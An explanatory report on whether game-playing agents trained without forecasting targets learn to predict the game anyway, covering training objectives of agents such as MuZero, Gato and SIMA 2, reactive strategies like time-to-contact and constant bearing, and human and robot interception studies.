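# Do game-playing agents learn to predict without being trained to? Evidence and ways to test it

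## What it would mean for a game-playing agent to predict

A game-playing agent is a program that receives what a video game shows, usually as images, and sends back button presses many times a second. Developers train many general-purpose agents to copy human players or to raise a score, and neither kind of training includes predicting what the game will do next. It is an open question whether such agents learn to predict the game anyway, and testing this is harder than it may seem.

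In a simple game, an agent might control a figure that has to cross a road. Cars come from the left at different speeds, crossing takes two seconds, and touching a car ends the game. The agent waits at the kerb, lets one car pass, steps out while a second is still some way off, and reaches the far side. Someone watching would probably conclude that the agent foresaw that the second car would arrive too late to hit it.

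An agent that crosses a road safely may have predicted where the car would be, but it could also have followed a fixed rule. Suppose crossing takes two seconds, and a car is 12 tiles away and moving at 4 tiles a second. An agent that forecasts the car's path would cross, because after two seconds the car would still be 4 tiles short. An agent with the rule "go if the distance is more than twice the speed" would also cross, because 12 is more than 8. A second and a half later, with the car 6 tiles away, both would stay on the kerb. The forecast and the rule amount to the same inequality, so the two agents make identical moves as long as cars hold their speed and stay in view, even though only the first works out where the car will be.

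### The agent and its training

At each step, the agent receives an observation, which usually shows only part of the state. The state is the whole situation in the game, including cars that have not yet driven onto the screen. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of each action a at time t, given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g.

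Policies vary widely in how much history they receive. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for more than 1,000 games that generates 16 actions at a time from a single frame. A single frame shows where a car is, but not how fast it is going unless blur or the way the car is drawn reveals its motion. Without such clues, this kind of policy could not even apply the rule about twice the speed. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent with a 24-second recent history and a further memory of several minutes, which has finished the main storyline of *Cyberpunk 2077* from raw pixels. An agent with a history can work out a car's speed by comparing frames, and its input still includes a car that disappeared two seconds ago. A network that processes such a stream of observations and actions in order is a sequence model. Most sequence models are transformers, the type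 of network behind current chatbots.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded play. Each training example pairs a history with the button the player pressed next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ, g) over all examples, which makes the recorded presses more probable. In the road game, the recordings would show when people stepped off the kerb. A network that steps off at the same moments fully meets the training objective, whether or not it predicts what the cars will do.

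Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent with a score instead of recordings. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward, without building a separate model of how the game changes. Many such agents do learn one kind of prediction, an estimate of the reward each available action will bring. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007) call this payoff anticipation in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*. An agent could correctly estimate that stepping out now leads to a low score without having any information about where the car will be in a second.

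Some current agents fall outside the question because they are trained to predict. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) lists joint world-action modelling alongside large-scale behaviour cloning in its short overview of the field. In joint modelling, the network learns to predict future observations together with actions, so we should expect to find forecasts in it.

### Five things that look alike from outside

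The standard way to describe the knowledge in dispute is as a forward model, the conditional probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. In the road game, it would give the probability of each possible next layout of cars, given the current layout and the button pressed. The knowledge may be approximate. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. If a car keeps its speed nine times in ten and brakes otherwise, an agent whose internal estimate is eight in ten has a forward model with an error of 0.1 on that transition.

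The formula includes the action because some forecasts depend on what the agent does. If the cars don't react to the figure, they will follow the same path whatever the agent does, so one can forecast them from observation alone. Forecasting where the figure will be requires knowing what the buttons do. If the cars swerve to avoid the figure, their paths depend on the buttons too. An agent might be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the other.

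Having a forward model is one of five conditions that people easily run together when they watch an agent play well.

| What the agent has | Meaning | At the road |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of the present | Information about the current state, sometimes including parts that are out of view | It registers a car 12 tiles to the left, moving right at 4 tiles a second |
| A reactive policy | The action depends only on what is visible now, including current speed and direction | It steps out whenever the distance is more than twice the speed |
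| A learned anticipatory response | An action timed for a coming event because training favoured that timing, without any representation of the event | It steps back when a horn sounds, before any car is in view, because stepping back at the horn paid off in training |
| An implicit forward model | Knowledge of how states follow from states and actions, which the agent uses although no training target asked for it | It loses sight of a car behind a billboard and holds still for as long as that car, at its own speed, needs to go past |
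| Planning | Choosing an action by representing and comparing its later consequences | It compares crossing now, which would strand it in front of a lorry in the next lane, with waiting for a gap through both lanes, and waits |

None of the behaviours in the right-hand column proves that the agent meets the condition to its left. An agent with enough practice at one billboard and one speed of car could wait in the same way out of habit, and an agent with a fixed rule about lorries could choose the same gap. The conditions can also overlap. Stepping back at the horn is reactive in that the agent can hear the horn now, but it has its own row because the action suits an event the agent has not yet perceived, which is why an observer credits the agent with foresight.

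The main division follows Butz and colleagues. It separates controllers that evolution or a designer has tuned so well that they seem to look ahead from systems whose behaviour depends on a representation of the future. Butz and colleagues call the first kind "implicitly" anticipatory, meaning that it has no knowledge of the future. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses "implicit" for nearly the opposite case, in which a policy contains predictive structure that influences what it does, but nobody can query that structure or run it forward as a separate simulator. The table uses "implicit" in Oh's sense.

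Representations of the present are the most likely to be mistaken for predictions. A network that encodes a car's position and speed has the information it needs to extrapolate the car's future position, but it may never do so. A researcher could read those two quantities from the network and calculate where the car will be, but that would be the researcher's prediction rather than the network's.

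The border between having a forward model and planning with it is less sharp. Full planning compares several courses of action, which takes a lot of computation. Butz and colleagues describe a less demanding method, in which a system simulates only what will happen if it carries on as usual, and changes course if the result is bad. At the kerb, this would mean simulating the habitual crossing once and calling it off if a car appears in the simulation. Such an agent uses a forecast without comparing alternatives. Other learning systems simulate experience during training to improve their habits, then act only from habit when they play. Butz and colleagues warn that behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish this case from planning during play.

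### Two starting positions

How much credit the successful crossing deserves depends on what one thought beforehand, and there are two well-established things to think.

In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. On this account, intelligent behaviour can come from a tight loop of perceiving and acting, without an internal copy of the surroundings. A stored copy takes effort to build and starts to go out of date at once, whereas an agent driving on a road can look again a thirtieth of a second later. Brooks was arguing against the AI tradition of having a program keep an inventory of the objects around it, identifying each one and following it over time. A historical review with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that critics often took the essay to advocate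 no representation whatever, so it is unwise to rely much on that reading.

The argument suits video games fairly well because the screen refreshes dozens of times a second, so an agent can look again with little effort. It applies less well when looking again does not help, for instance when a billboard hides a car, or when a character has jumped and cannot change direction until it lands.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik set out the rival view in 1943. In a passage that Stepp and Turvey (2009) quote in *On strong anticipation*, he supposes that an organism carries a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives, pick the best, and respond to situations before they arise. Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluding that their theorem made model-making "compulsory" for the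 simplest of the best possible regulators. By "model", however, they mean a mapping from the system's events to the regulator's responses, and the rule about twice the speed comes close to being one.

Stepp and Turvey lean towards Brooks's side. They call anticipation "weak" when it comes from an internal model and "strong" when it comes from a lawful coupling between the organism and its surroundings. For example, a baseball fielder can end up where the ball lands by running so that the ball's image keeps moving in a particular way. The labels describe where anticipation comes from, not how capable the anticipator is, so a strong anticipator may be the simpler device.

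The two positions imply different interpretations of the same score. If competent control requires a forward model, every clean crossing is some evidence that the agent has one. If Brooks is right, a good reactive policy would also produce clean crossings, so they are very weak evidence of a model. Richens and colleagues observe that agents without explicit models now handle a wide range of tasks, much as Brooks expected, but also that evidence is mounting that some of these agents learn models implicitly. General arguments like these cannot settle whether a particular trained network has a forward model, which requires examining the network itself.

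### Why "world model" means different things

Researchers often frame the question as whether agents have "world models", but the term is a poor guide to what they have shown. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it still has no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, it refers fairly precisely to a learned transition model with a reward predictor, which an agent can use to plan in imagination. Elsewhere, the survey notes, a video generator may be called a world model because its clips score well for realism, even if it cannot take actions as input. The survey proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast states given actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data. *WorldFoundry* (2026) also criticizes the lack of an accepted definition and offers its own, as do several other papers from that year.

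For game-playing agents, a different ambiguity in the term "world model" causes more confusion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds that the term has two overlapping senses, one centred on understanding the present situation and the other on predicting what comes next. An author using the first sense can report a world model after finding that an agent's network encodes where the cars are, and a reader who assumes the second will think the network forecasts where they will go. Richens and colleagues avoid this confusion by reserving the term for predictive models and excluding representations of the state alone.

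Zhu defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition is reasonable for an introductory text but too easy to satisfy as a test. Almost any agent that crosses the road would qualify because it represents the cars, and Zhu grants that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Only the strict definition leaves open whether such an agent has a world model, so this report uses the term to mean a forward model of the environment, except where an author plainly means less.

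### What each kind of test can support

The first thing to check about an agent is its training targets. If the developers trained the network to forecast frames, a forecast inside it shows that the training worked, and the prediction is not implicit. The next step is to look for reactive rules that would produce the same play, because a score that such a rule can reach is not evidence of prediction. Theory can help by identifying tasks at which no agent could succeed without a forward model, but its results hold for idealised agents, and a real agent may not meet the conditions.

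Behavioural tests can hide the cars or delay the picture. An agent that still crosses safely must be using something other than the current view. This suggests memory or extrapolation, though the agent may only have learned a well-timed habit. To look inside the network, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read a chosen quantity from its internal activations, such as a car's position one second ahead. A successful probe supports the claim that the activations contain information about the future. To show that the agent's own processing contributed anything, researchers need to compare the result with that of the same probe on the agent's raw inputs. Even then, the agent may not use the information. Evidence of use comes from interventions, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the figure's movements change to fit the altered forecast.

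Researchers can repaint the cars, use unfamiliar speeds or add a traffic rule to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on what causes collisions or on something that merely accompanied them in training. These changes can also show how far from the training conditions the agent can still play well. Showing that the agent plans requires the most evidence, because a researcher would have to find representations of what follows from at least two different actions and show that the agent's choice depends on comparing them.

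## Checking whether training already contained a forecast

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Developers often publish the loss, so anyone can check when the target in each term became known. The button a player pressed as the latest frame appeared is a target from the present, but a network that learns to match a frame, score or button press from later in the recording has learned to forecast something.

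Training objectives fall into three groups. Action-only objectives give the network nothing in the future to predict. Reward-forecasting objectives train it to predict later rewards or their sum, and state-forecasting objectives train it to predict later states or observations. A forecast found inside a network after action-only training is the best evidence that agents learn to predict without being trained to.

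### Objectives that score only actions

Written as a loss to minimise, the behaviour-cloning objective is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, g)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and a, h and g for action, history and task as before. Each term depends only on the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. If a player stepped off the kerb, the term is 0.22 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if it gave it 0.5. The next frame appears one term later, to the right of the bar, as part of the history from which the network predicts the next press. No term compares that frame with a prediction made by the network. A network with no information about where the cars are going has a higher loss only if this makes it worse at predicting the recorded action, so behaviour cloning could lead to forecasting only in this way.

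*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of training for Pixels2Play, an agent that plays 3D games at 20 actions a second. The recordings cover more than 8,300 hours of human play, or about 600 million frame-action pairs. They include the next frame, but only the keyboard and mouse actions serve as training targets.

A diagram of the network is not enough to establish this, because the same architecture can serve for either kind of training. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, built Gato, a single transformer that plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. They cut all its data into tokens, the units that a transformer processes, and put them in one long sequence: the patches of a frame, then the action, then the patches of the next frame. Language models learn from such sequences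 by predicting every token from the ones before it. If Reed and colleagues had applied that recipe unchanged, Gato would have learned to forecast images. They prevented this with a mask, which for one sequence gives the loss

L(θ) = −Σₗ m(l) log p_θ(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

The factor m(l) is 1 if the token sₗ is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Image patches and joint readings get a 0, so errors in predicting them add nothing to the sum. Reed and colleagues mention predicting them as possible future work. Gato still reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of its 604 tasks, so it learned whatever it needed to know about how those tasks unfold without being trained to predict the next frame.

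Future information can also come in through the inputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, score only actions, but they give the network the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end of the recording. When the agent plays, the user supplies the return they would like and the network produces an action to go with it. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R | s, a)

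so a network that gets the left-hand side right for every return R has in effect learned how the chance of that return depends on the action. If the recordings include both safe and fatal crossings, the network has to associate waiting with high returns and stepping out too early with low ones. Decision Transformer therefore has no future target but can still learn which actions pay. For the purposes of this check, it is safer to count it among the reward forecasters.

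### Forecasts of reward

The most common reward forecast is a value function, which estimates

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The value of a state s is the expected sum of rewards from s onwards if the agent keeps to its policy. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value is a forecast of a single number, and very different futures can have the same value. Suppose that reaching the far side of the road earns one point and a collision earns none. Leaving the discount aside, a value of 0.5 fits both a car that brakes half the time and a billboard that hides a car half the time. The network may well use the cars' positions to compute the value, but the loss does not require it to predict where the cars will go.

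The discount also indicates how far ahead the forecast reaches. With γ = 0.99, the weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, as if the next 100 steps counted in full and later ones didn't count at all. At 20 decisions a second, that is 5 seconds. The weight actually falls gradually, from 0.67 for the point earned by a two-second crossing (40 steps) to 0.37 for a reward 5 seconds away and about 0.002 for one 30 seconds away. A value function with this discount therefore gives an agent some reason to learn what leads to a collision in the next few seconds, but almost none to learn about the next minute.

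In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) explicitly trained a sequence model to forecast rewards in 41 Atari games. The network predicts the return, then the action, then the immediate reward, simplified to −1, 0 or +1. Because the reward comes after the action in the sequence, the network learns a small part of a forward model, namely whether an action in a given situation is about to gain or lose points. Lee and colleagues chose not to predict future observations, partly because generating images would have required a larger network. Their agent reached 126% of human-level performance across the 41 games, so it didn't need training on future images to play them competently.

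### What MuZero's model contains

It is harder to say whether MuZero's training already contained a forecast. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero to play board games and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and a new hidden state. A prediction function then estimates the new state's value and gives a probability for each possible next action. To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which applies the dynamics function along many possible sequences of actions.

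In training, Schrittwieser and colleagues run the dynamics function through five actions that the agent actually took, and compare the outputs with what followed. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss is

Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to 5

No term in MuZero's loss compares the hidden state with a later screen. In the road game, the hidden state could leave out the colour of the cars, and even cars too far away to matter, without increasing the loss. MuZero is therefore trained to forecast reward, but it has to work out the effect of each action through a chain of internal states. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the game those states contain.

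In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from MuZero's hidden states. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few steps into the future and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout the decoder failed to draw the ball even in the current frame. That agent still averaged about 359 points, so it probably had some information about the ball. The decoder could leave the ball out with only a small error because the ball covers very few pixels. The clear pictures also need caution, because Guei and colleagues included the decoder's error in the loss for the whole network, which encourages it to store the details of the screen. MuZero trained with only the original loss might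 represent less.

He, Moerland and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* by testing MuZero on rewards, which it does learn to forecast. They used Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the real game would give. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, and they were larger for actions the agent rarely chose.

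He and colleagues then removed two aids that normally support the search: the learned policy that steers it towards promising actions, and the value estimates at the end of each line. With only the model, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. The test was demanding because plans could run to 128 steps in the landing task after training on 10, and to 32 in Breakout after training on 5. Still, the result suggests that MuZero's model is reliable mainly for behaviour close to what the agent usually does. If explicit training on the results of actions produces a forward model this limited, we would need good evidence to conclude that an agent without such training has a better one.

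### Forecasts of states and observations

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a network that looks much like Decision Transformer, but with a different loss. Their Trajectory Transformer maximises

Σₜ [log P(sₜ | τ₍<t₎) + log P(aₜ | sₜ, τ₍<t₎) + log P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τ₍<t₎)]

where τ₍<t₎ is everything before step t. The middle term alone would be behaviour cloning. The first term scores the network on the next state given the previous states and actions, so it trains a forward model directly. The states here are lists of numbers that describe a simulated moving body, which are much easier to predict than images. Janner and colleagues had the network generate 100 steps of movement and could not tell the result by eye from the real thing. A conventional model that predicted one step at a time had drifted into physically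 implausible movements by then.

Robotics researchers now often do the same with video. An ordinary vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs control actions, usually for a robot. A world-action model also predicts what the camera will see. *EVO-WAM* (2026) writes this as a joint distribution p(V, A | h, ℓ) over future video V and actions A, given the recent context h and the instruction ℓ. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) distinguishes cascaded designs, in which a video predictor passes its frames to a separate policy, from joint designs, in which the prediction error also trains the part that produces actions. The policy itself is trained to forecast only in joint designs.

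Watching an agent run may not reveal whether it was trained to predict. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) includes GR-1, which learns to predict future frames in pretraining and both frames and actions in fine-tuning, but needs to output only actions when it controls a robot. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes a similar system, Fast-WAM, which predicts video in training but only actions in use. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs of these systems could easily mistake them for behaviour-cloned policies.

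*JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy to predict the numbers that its own image encoder will produce for a later observation, rather than the future image itself. Adding this target raised mean success across nine simulated tasks compared with an action-only version, and the ranking held in 630 trials on a physical robot. If behaviour cloning had already given the network all the predictive information it could use, the extra target should have helped little. Chen and colleagues, however, found no improvement when they trained Decision Transformer to predict states or returns as well as actions. Their network may already have had that information or may not have needed it, and performance alone cannot show which.

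### Less obvious sources of predictive knowledge

Some losses depend on the future even though their targets include no future frames or rewards. NitroGen outputs 16 actions from one frame, so its targets include buttons that the player pressed after that frame. At 20 actions a second, 16 actions would cover 0.8 seconds. Suppose a car clears the crossing half a second after the frame, and the player then steps out. To match the tenth action, the network has to estimate from the current frame when the gap will open, because the player's button press depended on where the car was by then. The network could do this with a learned mapping from layouts to delays, so success would not show that it represents the car's path. Still, training on these targets favours information about the near future more directly than one-action behaviour cloning does.

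A larger source is the data a network learned from before it controlled anything. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot policy trained on 970,000 demonstrations and built on Llama 2, a language model. During action training, the policy receives a single image and the loss covers only action tokens, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains. But the underlying model had already learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and later in text paired with images. Text often describes what happens when someone drops a glass or steps in front of a car. A network that predicts such text well has learned something about consequences, at least as people describe them. This knowledge may or may not affect how the policy moves a robot arm, but it complicates the probing results on OpenVLA discussed later.

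Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 is more closely tied to its pretraining. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, on recorded human play. They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data, which they found crucial for preserving abilities such as reasoning and dialogue. They also had a larger Gemini model write out reasoning for a small set of recordings, and trained SIMA 2 to produce such reasoning before it acts. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded completed tasks and correct answers to questions. SIMA 2 could therefore put a forecast into words and act on it, using knowledge Gemini had before this training. Finding a forecast inside SIMA 2 would not show that learning to act had produced it.

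Training targets can themselves come from looking ahead. MuZero's policy learns to match the action probabilities produced by its tree search, which already reflect what the search found several moves later. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained agent still played Atari well when it chose moves from its policy without searching, and suggested that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. The network could have done this by learning to look ahead internally, or by memorising which moves suit which kinds of position. The same ambiguity affects a chess network discussed in a later section, which was trained on search results and provides some of the best evidence of internal planning. It also affects recordings of human play, though less strongly, since people look ahead before they press a button.

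Labelling actions with the help of later frames is mostly not a leak, though it looks like one. To train an earlier version of Pixels2Play on online videos with no record of the buttons pressed, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, trained a second network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and used its guesses as labels. Later frames thus helped to produce the targets, but each target was still the action at the present step, and the policy did not receive those later frames as input.

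### Four current agents

The table applies the check to three game-playing agents and, for comparison, one robot policy.

| Agent and source | What its action training scores | Are later frames a target? | Other sources of predictive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels2Play, Yue and colleagues | The player's keyboard and mouse action at each step | No | Few, because the main network starts from scratch |
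| NitroGen, Magne and colleagues | The player's next 16 gamepad actions | No | Later actions among the targets; a pretrained image encoder |
| SIMA 2, *SIMA 2* | Text that encodes actions, reasoning and dialogue, followed by rewards for completed tasks and correct answers | No | Gemini's pretraining, which continues during fine-tuning; written reasoning; several actions at a time |
| OpenVLA, *OpenVLA* | One robot action for each image | No | A language model pretrained on text and images |

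None of the four has to predict what the game or camera will show next. They differ in how strongly a forecast found inside them would suggest that it came from learning to act. Pixels2Play is the best candidate because it receives a history of frames and its main network had no earlier training on text or video that could have supplied the forecast. Yue and colleagues have already used it to study which features of the screen drive its actions, and their results belong with the tests of distractors.

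NitroGen is a poorer candidate because it uses only a single frame and because of how its developers selected the recordings. To keep the model from producing too many empty actions, Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time. This is sensible for general play, but it removes many of the long waits in which a player stands still and lets the danger pass.

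For SIMA 2 and OpenVLA, researchers would need to separate the effects of the two stages of training. They could look for the same forecast in the underlying model before it learned to act, or train an identical network on the same actions from random starting weights. A forecast that appears only after action training would be much better evidence that learning to act produced it.

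## How an agent can avoid moving obstacles without predicting them

An agent may never need to predict, even in a game full of moving objects, because it can use quantities in the current frame and the few before it to tell which objects are on a collision course and which will pass by. A test for prediction therefore has to include situations where a policy that reacts to those quantities would fail.

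### Speed and time to contact

Most of these quantities depend on velocity, which an agent can get by comparing frames. If a car moves from pixel column 100 to column 104 between frames a twentieth of a second apart, it is moving right at 80 pixels a second. Developers often stack the last few frames into one input to allow this comparison, but a network with a memory can instead store the earlier position.

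When an object comes straight at the agent, its size on the screen and the rate at which that size grows are enough to give the time left until contact. Suppose an object of width W is at distance D and approaches at a constant speed v. Unless it is very close, it fills a visual angle of about θ = W/D, and this angle grows at the rate θ̇ = Wv/D². Dividing one by the other gives

θ / θ̇ = (W/D) / (Wv/D²) = D/v

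which is the time to contact. The width cancels out, so the agent doesn't need to know how large, how far away or how fast the object is. Binaee, Starynska and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Temporal Dynamics of Information in Visually Guided Predictive Control*, give this ratio its usual name, tau. In a first-person game that runs at 20 frames a second, a lorry might grow from 40 to 41 pixels wide between two frames. It will then arrive in 40 frames, or two seconds. An agent could dodge whenever the ratio fell below one second.

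Tau is an estimate of how long the lorry will take to arrive, but the agent calculates it by dividing one present quantity by another and doesn't have to represent where the lorry will be along the way. The estimate is correct only if the lorry keeps the same speed.

Tau is of little use in many games because it requires the object to grow on the screen. *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* (Márquez and Treviño, 2026), a review of research on how people intercept moving targets, notes that tau fails for sideways motion, views from above and third-person views. An agent that sees the road from above would have to divide distance by speed instead. A car 12 tiles away moving at 4 tiles a second will arrive in 3 seconds.

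### The constant-bearing rule

An agent can also use the bearing of an object that approaches at an angle to tell whether the object is on course to hit it. The bearing is the direction from the agent to the object, measured against a fixed axis. If the bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction.

Suppose an obstacle starts at (10, 10) and moves left 1 unit per step, while the agent starts at (0, 0) and moves up 1 unit per step. After t steps, the obstacle is 10 − t units to the right of the agent and 10 − t units above it. These distances are equal, so the obstacle's bearing from the agent stays at 45 degrees until the two meet at (0, 10). If the agent moves at only 0.8 units per step, the obstacle is 10 − t units to the right and 10 − 0.8t units above, so the bearing changes.

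| Step | Bearing at agent speed 1 | Distance | Bearing at agent speed 0.8 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 14.1 | 45° | 14.1 |
| 2 | 45° | 11.3 | 46° | 11.6 |
| 5 | 45° | 7.1 | 50° | 7.8 |
| 8 | 45° | 2.8 | 61° | 4.1 |
| 10 | Collision | 0 | 90° | 2.0 |

The slower agent comes no closer than about 1.6 units, at around step 11. An agent could therefore avoid collisions without working out where the paths cross, by slowing down, speeding up or turning whenever an approaching object's bearing stays constant.

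The rule needs some tolerance, because large objects can touch even if their centres miss. It is also less informative at long range, where an object that will miss by a wide margin can look much like one that will hit. The bearing drifts by mu/r² radians per step, where m is the distance by which the two will miss, u is their relative speed and r is their current distance. In the example, the drift grows from 0.6 degrees per step at the start to 1.9 degrees per step by step 5.

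In a first-person game, an agent travelling straight ahead can apply the rule directly to the screen, where an object on a collision course stays in the same place and grows. The angle between the agent's heading and the object also stays constant. *Timing of steering actions in locomotor interception of targets following curving trajectories* treats holding this angle constant as a separate strategy for catching a target, because it differs from the constant-bearing strategy once the agent turns.

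As with the rule about twice the speed, a forecast would pick out the same collisions as the bearing rule while objects hold their course and speed. An agent that calculated a meeting point and walked straight to it would also hold the target's bearing constant, without using the bearing rule.

### The dispute over people and animals

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people and animals catch moving targets by using internal models, as Craik's account holds, or through the direct coupling that Stepp and Turvey favour, which this field calls on-line control. One way to test the two accounts is to hide the target, because an internal model could keep guiding the movement while the target is out of sight.

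In *Intercepting a moving target*, Zhao and Warren (2017) tested the two accounts by making the target harder to see. Ten people wearing a virtual-reality headset walked to intercept a green bar that moved at 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 metres a second. After 2.5 seconds, the bar either stayed clear, blurred to one of four degrees or vanished for the remaining four seconds or so. People with a good internal model should have kept turning towards the meeting point after the bar vanished. Instead, they carried on in roughly the same direction and fell short of the faster targets by up to a metre. They still intercepted the slowest target accurately, but they had nearly finished turning towards it before it vanished.

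The blurred trials helped rule out an internal model that is constantly updated from what the person sees. Such a model would get worse as the blur increased, but it should recover when the target vanished, because no more bad information would be coming in. Zhao and Warren found that errors grew with blur and then jumped when the target vanished. They acknowledge that a model that fades quickly would also fit these results, but they consider on-line control the simpler explanation.

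*Zhao's* doctoral thesis adds an example of anticipation that apparently did not come from a model.

In *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (2015), people learned to adjust their heading before a target changed speed. But when the target was out of sight after the change, they always turned by the same angle. This looks like a response they learned through practice and timed to anticipate a familiar event.

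Some of the best evidence for internal models comes from experiments with falling balls. *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which people intercepted a ball that rolled and then fell under different levels of simulated gravity. Their timing suited Earth's gravity whatever the simulated level, so they acted too early when gravity was weak and too late when it was strong. Hiding the ball during the fall made no significant difference. According to the paper, people were using prior knowledge of how things fall rather than extrapolating from visible motion alone.

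People may have learned how long falls take without simulating the ball's position throughout the fall. Binaee and colleagues reproduced people's hand and eye movements during a half-second gap in their view of a ball's flight, using networks that map what was visible before the gap directly to later movements. The two sides also tested different abilities. People see balls fall under the same law every day, whereas Zhao and Warren's participants had to keep track of an unfamiliar target for about four seconds.

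Lin and Leonardo's *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (2017) describes how a dragonfly simplifies steering by keeping its prey directly overhead, its body in line with the prey's flight and its eyes on the prey. The paper also refers to complex internal models that guide these manoeuvres, so a dragonfly may use both a simple rule and a model.

Márquez and Treviño conclude that neither pure prediction nor pure reaction explains human interception well. People's corrections often take effect 150 to 250 milliseconds after the visual information arrives, so they have a reason to compensate for motion during the delay. But it is difficult to measure how much they predict. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (Treviño, Martín and colleagues, 2026) had 53 adults chase a dot with a joystick, and one analysis classified a position as predictive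 if it was ahead of the dot along its direction of travel. By that measure, the agent in the worked example would be predictive at every step before the collision, although it only moves straight up. Being ahead of a target is therefore weak evidence of prediction unless a reactive controller would have fallen behind.

### What learned robot navigation shows

Researchers can control what information an artificial agent receives. In *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2021) trained agents to control simulated vehicles, giving only some of them the obstacles' velocities. In the simpler of two tasks, the vehicle moved forward at a fixed speed and had to steer through a 50-metre gap between two obstacles that drifted sideways together. An agent that received only current positions almost always missed the gap. Adding the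 two previous observations, either stacked with the current one or through a memory, helped greatly but did not fully make up for the missing velocities.

A vehicle that kept the middle of the gap at a constant bearing would get through, although Hart and colleagues describe this task as anticipating a trajectory. In their harder task, the vehicle had to pass each of 12 obstacles on a prescribed side, and the obstacles had different velocities. Stacking frames or adding memory did not improve on using current positions alone in that task, even when they varied the environment and the training settings. Giving a network several frames therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to use speed, let alone to forecast.

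An agent can also avoid moving obstacles well without a separate prediction step. Everett, Chen and How (2021), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from a system that assumed nearby people would keep their velocity for the next second and penalised moves towards their predicted positions. They replaced it with a policy that maps everyone's current position, velocity and size directly to a speed and heading. The new policy had fewer collisions and reached its goals sooner as the number of people grew. They also changed the network and its training, so the improvement does not show that forecasting did harm, and the new policy might still compute something like a forecast internally.

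Memory can reduce collisions for reasons unrelated to predicting motion. Hoeller, Wellhausen and colleagues (*Learning a State Representation and Navigation in Cluttered and Dynamic Environments*, 2021) trained policies for a four-legged robot with a depth camera. In simulated scenes with moving obstacles, a policy that used only the current image collided in 25% of runs, compared with 13% for policies with a memory. The policy without memory also backed away twice as much, because it had no information about how fast an obstacle was approaching and had to allow for the worst case.

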